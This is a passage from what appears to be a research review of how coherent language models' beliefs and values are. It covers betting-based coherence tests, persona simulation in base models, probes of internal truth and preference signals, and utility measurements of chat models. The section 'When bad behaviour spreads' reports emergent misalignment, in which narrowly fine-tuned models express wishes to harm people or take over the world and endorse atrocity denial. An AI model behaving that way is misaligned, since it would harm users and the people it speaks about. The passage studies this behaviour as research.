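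Adding a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known mostly prevented the collapse. Eight of ten runs met the standard for stability, with a median negation profit of 0.0015 and slightly better accuracy on facts than models trained without the trader. The Brier penalty alone also made negations more consistent, but it left the profit from differences in format at 0.137, compared with 0.041 when combined with the trader. The combined method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one run in four still collapsed until Dragonevskiy adjusted the settings.

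In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou also trained a model with a penalty for losing bets and found that this improved coherence more than training on a Brier score did.

These results support Dragonevskiy's diagnosis that ordinary training includes no comparison between contexts. Even training on true answers didn't add one. In models trained only on facts, the profit from inconsistent comparisons (such as A above B, B above C, but not A above C) rose from 0.004 to 0.020. The profit was still small, but its rise shows that a model can become less coherent as it becomes more accurate. However, the extra training was brief and used yes/no questions, so it may affect a model differently from predicting a large body of text.

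### New evidence and actions

Coherence also limits how beliefs may change. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven chat models part of a patient's record, measured the probability each assigned to diabetes, then revealed the rest of the record and measured that probability again. They also obtained the models' estimates of how likely the extra measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes's rule to calculate what the second probability should have been.

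The mean squared gap between the calculated and actual answers ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B (a typical gap of about 24 percentage points) to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 50 points). Every model except GPT-4o predicted the real diagnosis less well from the whole record than from part of it.

Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability estimate favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. The prompt included the market's odds, which could reasonably have led a model to revise its estimate. But a model that simply adopted those odds would have had no reason to prefer either side, and the models' choices stayed quite stable when the researchers changed the goal of the betting.

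A forecaster's present probability must also equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Suppose she gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow but thinks this evening's forecast is equally likely to move her to 90% or to 30%. The average is 60%, so she should already be at 60%. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if *D* is the distance between the present and expected future predictions, a trader can take up to *D*/(1 + *D*) of the forecaster's wealth for certain. Here *D* is 0.1, so she could lose about 9%.

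They tested statistical models rather than language models, though they cite earlier evidence that language models also fail this requirement. One of their models, TabPFN, is a neural network that learns to predict missing values in tables. A version of it made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets. Yet by their measure, on every classification dataset it was at least ten times as incoherent as a standard approximation to Bayesian updating, which was usually less accurate. This is a counterexample to the idea that models that predict well are also coherent, and it qualifies the strong correlation that Andrews and Sarkar found among their 15 models.

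### Stated and internal probabilities

A trader can bet only against the probabilities a model gives, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that these may not be its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares models' stated estimates of hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card, with internal estimates that a probe read from their activations. The probe was more accurate in four of five tests. In the early rounds, changes in the internal estimates also followed Bayes's rule more closely than changes in the stated ones, but this advantage faded as the games went on. In repeated games with two possible moves, the correlation between the internal changes and those Bayes's rule requires had fallen by more than half by round ten.

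Sobotka and colleagues trained the probe on the right answers, so it recovers the most accurate information in the activations, but the model may not use that information. When they altered the activations to suggest a different opponent, the model's moves changed only slightly. If the models had played the best response to the probe's estimates, they would have scored higher in about 95% of the two-move games.

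Smolin and Wilder are more favourable to stated probabilities, which they found to be fairly good measures of the beliefs that best explain a model's choices, especially in highly capable models.

Counting sampled answers, as Matta and colleagues did, also has a weakness with chat models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model may be able to describe how often each answer should occur and still not produce the answers at those rates. The base models in the study could already describe the distributions, so that ability didn't come from chat training.

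### Base models and size

Almost all of these measurements come from chat models, including all 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's study, so they can't show how much incoherence comes from predictive training. Later training can raise or lower coherence. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model became 15% less consistent on Matta and colleagues' two-step questions after further training on human preferences. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, but that models with extra training on a narrow task often do.

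The few direct comparisons of base and fine-tuned models show no large difference. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), Mistral's base and chat models were about equally good at keeping their answers logically consistent. Sobotka and colleagues report that base versions of their models behaved similarly.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on base models and model size. The researchers tested five families of base models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author. The researchers measured how much the remark changed the model's odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and compared this with the change that Bayes's rule requires. The required change depends on how much more likely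 the remark is, according to the model, to come from someone who has named Austen than from someone who has named Shakespeare.

The correlation between the actual and required changes rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen2.5 model. Across all the models, it increased with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.91). It also tended to rise during training, but the increase was not statistically significant.

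All the models changed their odds too little. Suppose Shakespeare is initially twice as likely as Austen, and the remark is four times as likely to come from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader. Austen should then become twice as likely as Shakespeare. The largest Qwen2.5 model typically made only 48% of the required change on a logarithmic scale, which would leave the two authors about equally likely.

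A perfect predictor might also fail here, because the calculation compares a text in which the author's name comes before the remark with one in which it comes after. These are different documents, and what people write second may depend on what they wrote first.

The trend with size is still the clearest sign that better predictors of text become more coherent in some respect. But in the Austen example, the model is inferring a speaker's tastes rather than facts about the world. Greater coherence there means that the model is better at inferring which persona is speaking, and it would need that skill equally whether it had a single set of beliefs or was a conditional mixture.

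## Base models asked to write as different people

If a base model's values are a conditional mixture, describing a different author should change the values in its output, and the changes should match real differences between people. Researchers have tested this with opinion surveys, and the match is often fairly good. But the model's factual claims also change with the persona, so any difference in how it treats facts and values must be inside the network. Researchers have made few measurements there, nearly all on chat models.

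### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia to illustrate how a predictor infers an author's beliefs. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one list of statements, a third believe a different list, and a third believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without saying who wrote them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an author who believed the first list, 33% fitted one who believed the second, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both. By the middle of an article, a linear probe on the network's activations could identify the type of author 98% of the time.

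Andreas concludes that such a network as a whole believes neither list, and that only the authors it models have beliefs. In this example, beliefs are therefore a conditional mixture, as goals are in the argument about prediction. But this encyclopedia doesn't describe a real world. Nothing else in the articles depends on which list is right, so nothing in them would lead the network to favour either.

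Real models also change their factual answers with the persona. Andreas describes an experiment by Stephanie Lin and colleagues with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time after an ordinary prompt. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away the answers. The professor persona was still wrong 42% of the time, and some of those mistakes presumably came from gaps in what the network learned, which every persona shares.

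### Voters and their backgrounds

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, compared GPT-3, a large OpenAI base model, with people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies. For each person, they wrote a short first-person description, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. They had GPT-3 complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and noted which of the two main candidates it gave the higher probability. That candidate matched the person's actual vote 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the 2012 election and 89% for 2020, although GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

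Much of this was easy because the descriptions included the person's party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents, where random guessing would give about 50%.

In a less constrained test, the researchers asked GPT-3 for four words to describe each party's supporters. Given a description of one strong Republican, GPT-3 called Democrats "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The researchers showed lists by GPT-3 and by real people to 2,873 judges, who thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human ones. The judges also correctly guessed the writer's politics from GPT-3's lists 53% of the time, compared with 60% for the human lists and 33% by chance. So a few lines about a person changed the attitudes GPT-3 expressed, in roughly the way attitudes differ among Americans.

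### Life stories

A list of characteristics leaves out most of what makes one person's opinions differ from another's. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used life stories in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024). They prompted a base model with "Tell me about yourself" to produce about 10,000 stories, estimated each narrator's age, income and other characteristics, and matched the narrators to real respondents in Pew Research Center surveys. They then put each story before the survey questions in the prompt.

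The distance between the model's answers and the human ones is how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn one into the other. On a survey about food and medicine, the distance was 0.227 when the base model Llama-3-70B was given life stories and 0.238 when it was given a list of characteristics. Matching respondents to stories at random gave 0.270, so a suitable story helped. But two random halves of the human sample were only 0.057 apart, so even the best personas were about four times as far from the human answers as the two halves were from each other.

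*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) made the stories longer by simulating an interview. A base model doesn't always keep to one narrator in a text that long. It may write that someone grew up in California and later that they have always lived in another state. The researchers used a second model to reject answers that contradicted earlier ones or included irrelevant text, which reduced the distance from human answers by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones. Some of the personas' coherence therefore comes from the filter rather than the base model.

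Researchers tested five base models on how American partisans view each other. In a Pew survey, people rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence, and a party's own supporters rated it about 1.6 points higher than its opponents did. When the base model Mistral Small received only a list of characteristics, the gaps for the two parties were 0.05 and 0.12 points. With life stories, the gaps were 1.02 and 1.07 points. The model had evidently learned the difference in attitudes, but a label such as "Republican" in a list did little to elicit it.

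Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, extends the method to games in which people share money with supporters of their own party or the other one. Kang reports that base models reproduce the favouritism found among human players. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) builds its Democratic and Republican participants from the same interview questions.

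### Base models and chat models

Kang argues that many reported failures to simulate people come from telling chat models to play a part, and that base models would have done better. Moon and colleagues found chat models unsuitable for writing life stories because their answers were short and evasive. That result fits an earlier finding by Kang, Wright and colleagues that chat models assign much more probability to their own replies than to human ones.

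The survey figures are less clear. In the test of partisan ratings, the chat model GPT-4o produced gaps of 1.26 and 1.49 points, closer to the human figures than any of the base models did. However, its answers varied too little from one persona to the next, so its gaps were more than 60% larger than the human ones when divided by the spread of the answers. GPT-4o also used a different method from the base models, working from expert-style summaries of each life story and reasoning before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat training.

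Giving a model a persona can also change its questionnaire answers without changing much else. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), researchers told seven models to respond as members of various demographic groups, then compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. On two standard questionnaires, the changes were fairly similar to the real differences, with scores of 0.60 and 0.47, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers measured values from the probabilities the models assigned when generating text, the score was −0.03.

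*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that telling a model which country to consider changed its answers about values, but did not always move them closer to that country's survey results. Three of the four models did better when asked to predict the results than when asked to play a role. A model can know, as a fact about the world, what people in Norway value without expressing those values. It could therefore express different values depending on the prompt while drawing on a single consistent body of knowledge about what different people value.

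### Partisans' factual beliefs

One of the surveys Kang, Moon and colleagues used was about beliefs rather than values. Respondents judged whether supporters of each party would undermine democracy to help their own side. People tend to overestimate how willing their opponents are to do this, and the base models made the same mistake when given life stories.

Averaged over the five base models and both parties, the models' gaps were 72% as large as the human gap on the question about democracy, and 60% as large on the ratings of morality and intelligence. The comparison is rough, because the questions used different scales and a rating of someone's intelligence is partly a factual belief. Still, we see no sign that personas change the factual beliefs in a base model's output less than they change its attitudes.

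### Truthfulness as a trait of the speaker

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* treats truthfulness as part of the persona. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and applied a probe to its activations before it began to answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful better than guessing would, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. Since the answer didn't exist yet, the probe was probably detecting something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it, that suggested what sort of speaker would reply.

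Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the test questions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated ones from 39% to 74%. Training it on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%, and training it on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement. Alpaca seems to have learned which kind of speaker to imitate rather than new facts, although part of the gain may have come from patterns in the test, where "no" is often the right answer.

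The researchers then trained a small transformer from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 under one and 1 under the other. The researchers chose one meaning at random for each operator and called it true. Some authors usually used the true meanings and others usually used the false ones, and a label showed who had written each equation.

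When each author was consistently truthful or consistently untruthful, the model could predict how an author would use an operator the author had never used in training. When each author was truthful about a different set of operators, the model's predictions followed no such pattern, and it expected the most truthful of the new authors to use the false meaning.

Just before the model answered, its activations contained both the true and the false answer. For the most truthful author, probes recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time. For the least truthful author, they recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded only 24% to 48% of the time. The model apparently worked out both answers and chose between them based on which author it was writing as.

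In this experiment, factual claims are a conditional mixture inside the network as well as in its output. But nothing in the design would have led the model to treat true meanings differently from false ones. Both were equally easy to compute, and no other fact depended on which was right.

### Playing Darwin

The most informative experiment would give a base model different personas and measure how much its internal signals for both facts and values change. No such study has turned up, though one may exist. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) comes closest, but it used chat models and mainly measured signals for facts.

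The researchers had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each person, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They measured where the model placed the statements along a truth direction, scaled so that known false statements average 0 and known true ones average 1.

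After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, scored 87 out of 100 for being in character. But the character's false beliefs rose only 0.05 on the truth scale. When the researchers asked "Are you sure?", the model stood by only 14% of those beliefs, compared with 65% of true statements the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character.

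This roughly fits the argument about prediction. The model adopts the character's outlook but keeps its own record of the facts. However, the researchers assessed the outlook from the model's output and the facts partly from its activations, and using different methods could by itself produce a difference. The record of facts also wasn't completely fixed. A more intensive form of character training moved the false beliefs up the scale by 0.12, and the model then defended 62% of them.

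The result also seems to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that Gemma's truth direction followed the speaker on disputed subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether the statement was in the user's turn or the model's, so the statement's placement doesn't explain the disagreement. The two studies used different models, and a long conversation about chakras may have a stronger effect than an instruction to be Darwin.

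### A shared direction for preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured a model's values from its activations. They had the chat model Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a probe on those activations to predict how much the model preferred each task. They trained it only on the model's default assistant persona, then tested it on others, including an "evil" one.

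With the assistant persona, harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower on average than harmless ones. With the evil persona, they scored 1.2 points higher. The probe's scores had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. A probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences would have done badly here, since the two personas' preferences had a correlation of −0.15. Across six personas, adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other raised the chance of choosing the first task to about 95%, and reversing the change lowered that chance to about 5%.

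So personas with very different goals seem to partly share an internal representation of what they like, which is evidence against the idea that a network stores each persona's values separately. But personas can use the same direction to represent liking opposing things. The researchers looked for a common set of preferences behind all the personas, as the shoggoth view might suggest, and found no clear sign of one. The overlap in representation is also limited, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences.

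In the two studies, changing the persona reversed the preference signal in Gemma but hardly moved the truth signal in Llama. Together, these results are the best evidence that the argument's distinction between facts and values exists inside a network, but they are indirect. The studies used different models and personas, and Llama's chat training may have made its truth signal unusually stable.

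The preference direction also separates true statements from false ones. In Gemma, their average scores on it were about 1.9 standard deviations apart. Ying and colleagues similarly found that a probe for facts worked on ethical statements. Chat models, at least, may not represent "true" and "good" separately enough for researchers to measure one without the other.

### When bad behaviour spreads

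Narrow training can change a model's behaviour on subjects absent from the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure computer code also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by what a model learns in predictive training. To predict people and fictional characters, a network has to learn which traits go together. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in other people's programs is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes a malicious persona more probable. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it isn't a sign of malice, and the bad behaviour doesn't spread. Researchers also found that a feature in GPT-4o's activations that strongly controls emergent misalignment activates on quotations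 from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

Something similar seems to be true of good behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a direction in chat models that separates the helpful assistant from other personas. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

This suggests that the values a base model learns are less jumbled than "mixture" implies, because they come in groups that span many subjects, like those of the camps of authors in the earlier example. Facts can be grouped this way too. Marks and colleagues mention a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 1880s.

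Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment also affects the internal signal for truth. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to open questions 6% of the time. False statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible moved up the truth scale by 0.28, more than five times as far as the false beliefs of Darwin and the others moved after training in character. Neutral statements hardly moved. The model also stood by 56% of the false claims it was tested on, but only 35% of ordinary truths.

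The number of training examples doesn't explain the difference, because character training with the same number had a smaller effect. The researchers suggest that role play selects a character the network already contains, whereas the bad advice partly changes its model of the world. Whatever the mechanism, the training altered both the model's apparent values and its internal record of certain facts. People who deny an atrocity usually also have views about its victims, and a network that has learned to predict those people may not separate the factual claim from the views.

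## Measured preferences of chat models

Chat training gives a model a default persona, the assistant, which answers unless someone asks for a different one. So even if predictive training leaves a mixture of values, the assistant could have consistent preferences. Three research groups have measured chat models' preferences with similar methods and reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. One found that the preferences are coherent, and more so in larger models. Another found them much less coherent, and the third found that they don't affect how well a model does its work.

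### Choices between states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 chat models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times with the options in each order, and treated the share of answers for an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

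They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, for example, the better one should win 84% of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, so a mean and a variance for each of the 500 can explain the choices only if those choices are fairly orderly.

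In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted new choices better and cycles were rarer. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

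Some models always answered "A", or always "B", whichever order the options came in. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because the utilities fitted much better when they averaged the two orders, which counts such answers as ties. This reading is generous, since a model with no view at all would answer the same way. Models that strongly favoured one position also affect the trend with capability. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 without them, and a correlation based only on the models' ranks was no longer statistically significant. On another set of choices, the correlation without those models was only −0.25.

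Forced choices also can't reveal gaps in a model's preferences. The woman who couldn't rank a museum job against a school job would still name one if someone insisted on "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) counts a model's preferences as perfectly complete if the model puts all its probability on the options offered. Both measures show that a model answers the question, but not that it has a settled view.

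The ranking also depends on the persona. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as different American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. One network can therefore produce quite different rankings, much as *Simulators* would predict. The main experiment measured the coherence of one persona, the assistant.

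### Ladders of better and worse options

Fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices is fairly easy. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ has more of whatever makes A good. A model that prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+ has a cycle.

The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from their laboratory, MINT, shows a ladder for ten minutes of human happiness that runs from a faint flicker of contentment to joy more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

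The researchers compared every step with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But on average only 59.5% of the curves passed. In one case, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a chat model, chose between happiness and saving an alligator from death. It became less likely to choose the happiness when the happiness improved from the third step to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh.

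The table gives the percentage of curves that passed for the models tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than most of the others, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with size. They suggest that distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this. All three GPT models did much better with reasoning, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse.

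### What a failed curve shows

The scores make the models look more incoherent than they probably are. Each curve has six steps, and it fails if the win rate drops at any of them, even from 0.50 to 0.48. If each step had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, only 61% of curves would pass. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4-Mini's score of 74.3% corresponds to about 95% of steps going the right way, and GPT-5.4's 58.6% to about 91%.

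A fall in the win rate produces the cycle that Ajayi and colleagues describe only if the rate drops from above one half to below it. If a model chooses the fourth step over saving the alligator 90% of the time and the fifth step only 80% of the time, the drop is odd, but the model still prefers both steps to saving the alligator.

The test can also be too easy, because a flat curve passes. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1% of its curves, but a statistical test found a reliable rise in only 58.0%, so at least 22% passed without one. Those curves may still reflect coherent preferences, since someone might save the alligator however much happiness was on offer, but they do little to test a model's consistency.

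Some failures may come from the ladders themselves. Ajayi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, check whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 candidate ladders, 9 clearly passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders that passed the other checks. They argue that the models' high accuracy within ladders shows that the order of the steps was clear. This is good evidence about the order, but a step can be clearly better overall and still introduce something new that matters in a comparison with an alligator.

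The results by subject are the most relevant to the argument about prediction. With reasoning, 89% of curves passed on ladders about life and species, compared with 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreement about religion and freedom in their training text. The earlier arithmetic about shared answers implies the same pattern, since consistency should depend on how much authors agree. However, these results come from only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

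### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined whether fitted utilities affect what a model does. They had seven chat models choose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

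The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. They told the models that each piece was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. For each task, the model wrote one entry with an outcome from the top third of its ranking at stake and another with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing which outcomes were at stake.

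The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger differences in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better work when they could save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake.

The models could write better when something else in the prompt changed. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the entry won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. When success would fund something harmful, the writing got worse, and the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one with no stated consequence. So the judges could detect differences in quality, and the stakes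 could affect the writing. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may have little to do with a general ranking of outcomes.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the measured preferences don't act as incentives. The experiment supports this for effort, but a preference can guide behaviour in other ways. They cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, while effects on performance were mixed or absent. Developers presumably train an assistant to write a good essay whoever benefits from it, and to that extent they intended it not to respond to incentives.

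### How all three can be right

Most pairs from a list of 500 assorted outcomes differ widely in value. A model can prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact without having finely graded values, and a single ranking will predict many such choices. The ladders mostly test small differences, such as the one between a very happy ten minutes and the happiest ten minutes of someone's life, and the model must respond to each in the right direction. A model can therefore produce almost no cycles on the list and still fail many of the ladders.

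Ajayi and colleagues don't think the failures are noise, because the models usually gave the same answer each time they saw a comparison. But they had set the models to always give their most likely answer. With that setting, a 55% probability of choosing one option looks the same as certainty, so the repeated answers are weak evidence of firm preferences.

A consistent ranking also need not motivate action. A man might rank the rivers of Europe by beauty, give the same order every year, and never travel to see one. Similarly, a chat model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned what a helpful assistant would say it prefers. The ranking would then reflect consistent knowledge about a persona, which is evidence of epistemic coherence at least as much as practical coherence.

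### Stated probabilities and diagnoses

Studying a model's beliefs and decisions together can show whether the two are consistent. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four chat models patient records from four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diagnosing diabetes, assessing children with a fever, and assessing children who were crying. The model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and in a separate one it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

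The researchers did not assume how bad each kind of mistake was. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 20 of them. If the 30% reflects everything the model used to judge how likely the disease was, those 20 patients should be no more likely to have it than the other 80. If the disease turns out to be more common among the 20, the diagnoses used information about the illness that was not reflected in the stated probability.

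In all 16 combinations of model and task, the truth about the patient still helped to predict the model's decision after the researchers controlled for the model's stated probability. The improvement ranged from almost nothing to 23%, and it remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 after they also controlled for the information in the record. But the stated probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points when the researchers repeated the question, and a model that reported one stable belief with random error would also fail this test.

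As the stated probability of a condition rose, models almost always became more likely to diagnose it rather than rule it out. The main exception was Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, where half the comparisons between probability levels showed a significant reversal. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant reversals on any task.

Yamin and colleagues also tested the rule, described earlier, that a present probability must equal the average of the probabilities expected later. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program did. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities weren't consistently better at following the rule, and the researchers suggest that the two kinds of consistency may be different properties. This partly supports measuring epistemic coherence separately, although the decision tests measure how well actions fit beliefs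 and don't look for a stable ranking of outcomes.

### Bets, budgets and a common scale

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes separate tests for beliefs, for preferences and for the two together. The test for beliefs measures the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, the measure that Andrews and Sarkar used on stock forecasts.

The test for preferences uses shopping choices. Suppose a woman has £10 to spend on fruit. On Monday, apples cost £2 and oranges £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for £8, so on Monday she seems to prefer Monday's basket, and on Tuesday she seems to prefer Tuesday's. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no stable set of preferences fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if the test compares her choice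 only with baskets that cost less than 80% of what she spent, so her score is 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency.

Chat models can score almost perfectly on this measure. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. The test was fairly easy, with only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews also cites Wen's finding that giving models personas such as "economist" substantially reduced their consistency. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed during a test, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree.

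The joint test uses tickets that each pay £1 in one kind of weather. Suppose rain tickets cost 60p and dry tickets 40p, and a man buys six rain tickets and four dry ones. If he doesn't enjoy risk for its own sake, he must think the chance of rain is at least 60%. When the prices swap, he buys four rain tickets and six dry ones, which implies he thinks the chance of rain is at most 40%. No single belief about the weather, combined with a single attitude to money that doesn't favour risk, fits both purchases. According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run this test on a language model.

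Other researchers have tested models directly against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations, though models that reasoned for longer did substantially better. These results are hard to compare with some others because researchers give different conditions the same name. In *STEER* (2024), an early benchmark, "independence" in choices without risk means that adding a third option shouldn't change the choice between the first two, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it is a condition on gambles.

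Andrews also describes work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who showed that traders could exploit language models with Dutch books against their probabilities and money pumps against their preferences. The amount a trader can win depends on the size of the bets and budgets the researcher allows, so winnings may not give a common scale for the two kinds of incoherence.

None of this work puts inconsistency in beliefs and inconsistency in goals on one scale. Andrews's test for beliefs gives a profit per pound staked, the shopping test gives a share of a budget, and the joint test is based on ratios between payouts, so a score of 0.02 on one test doesn't show how serious a score of 0.02 is on another. The joint test gives a single number, but it can't show whether beliefs or goals are responsible. The man with the tickets, for example, may have changed his mind about the weather, or he may have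 no stable attitude to money.

Chawla and colleagues come closer, because they applied the same statistical test to facts and values and found mixtures of rankings in both.

### The effect of later training

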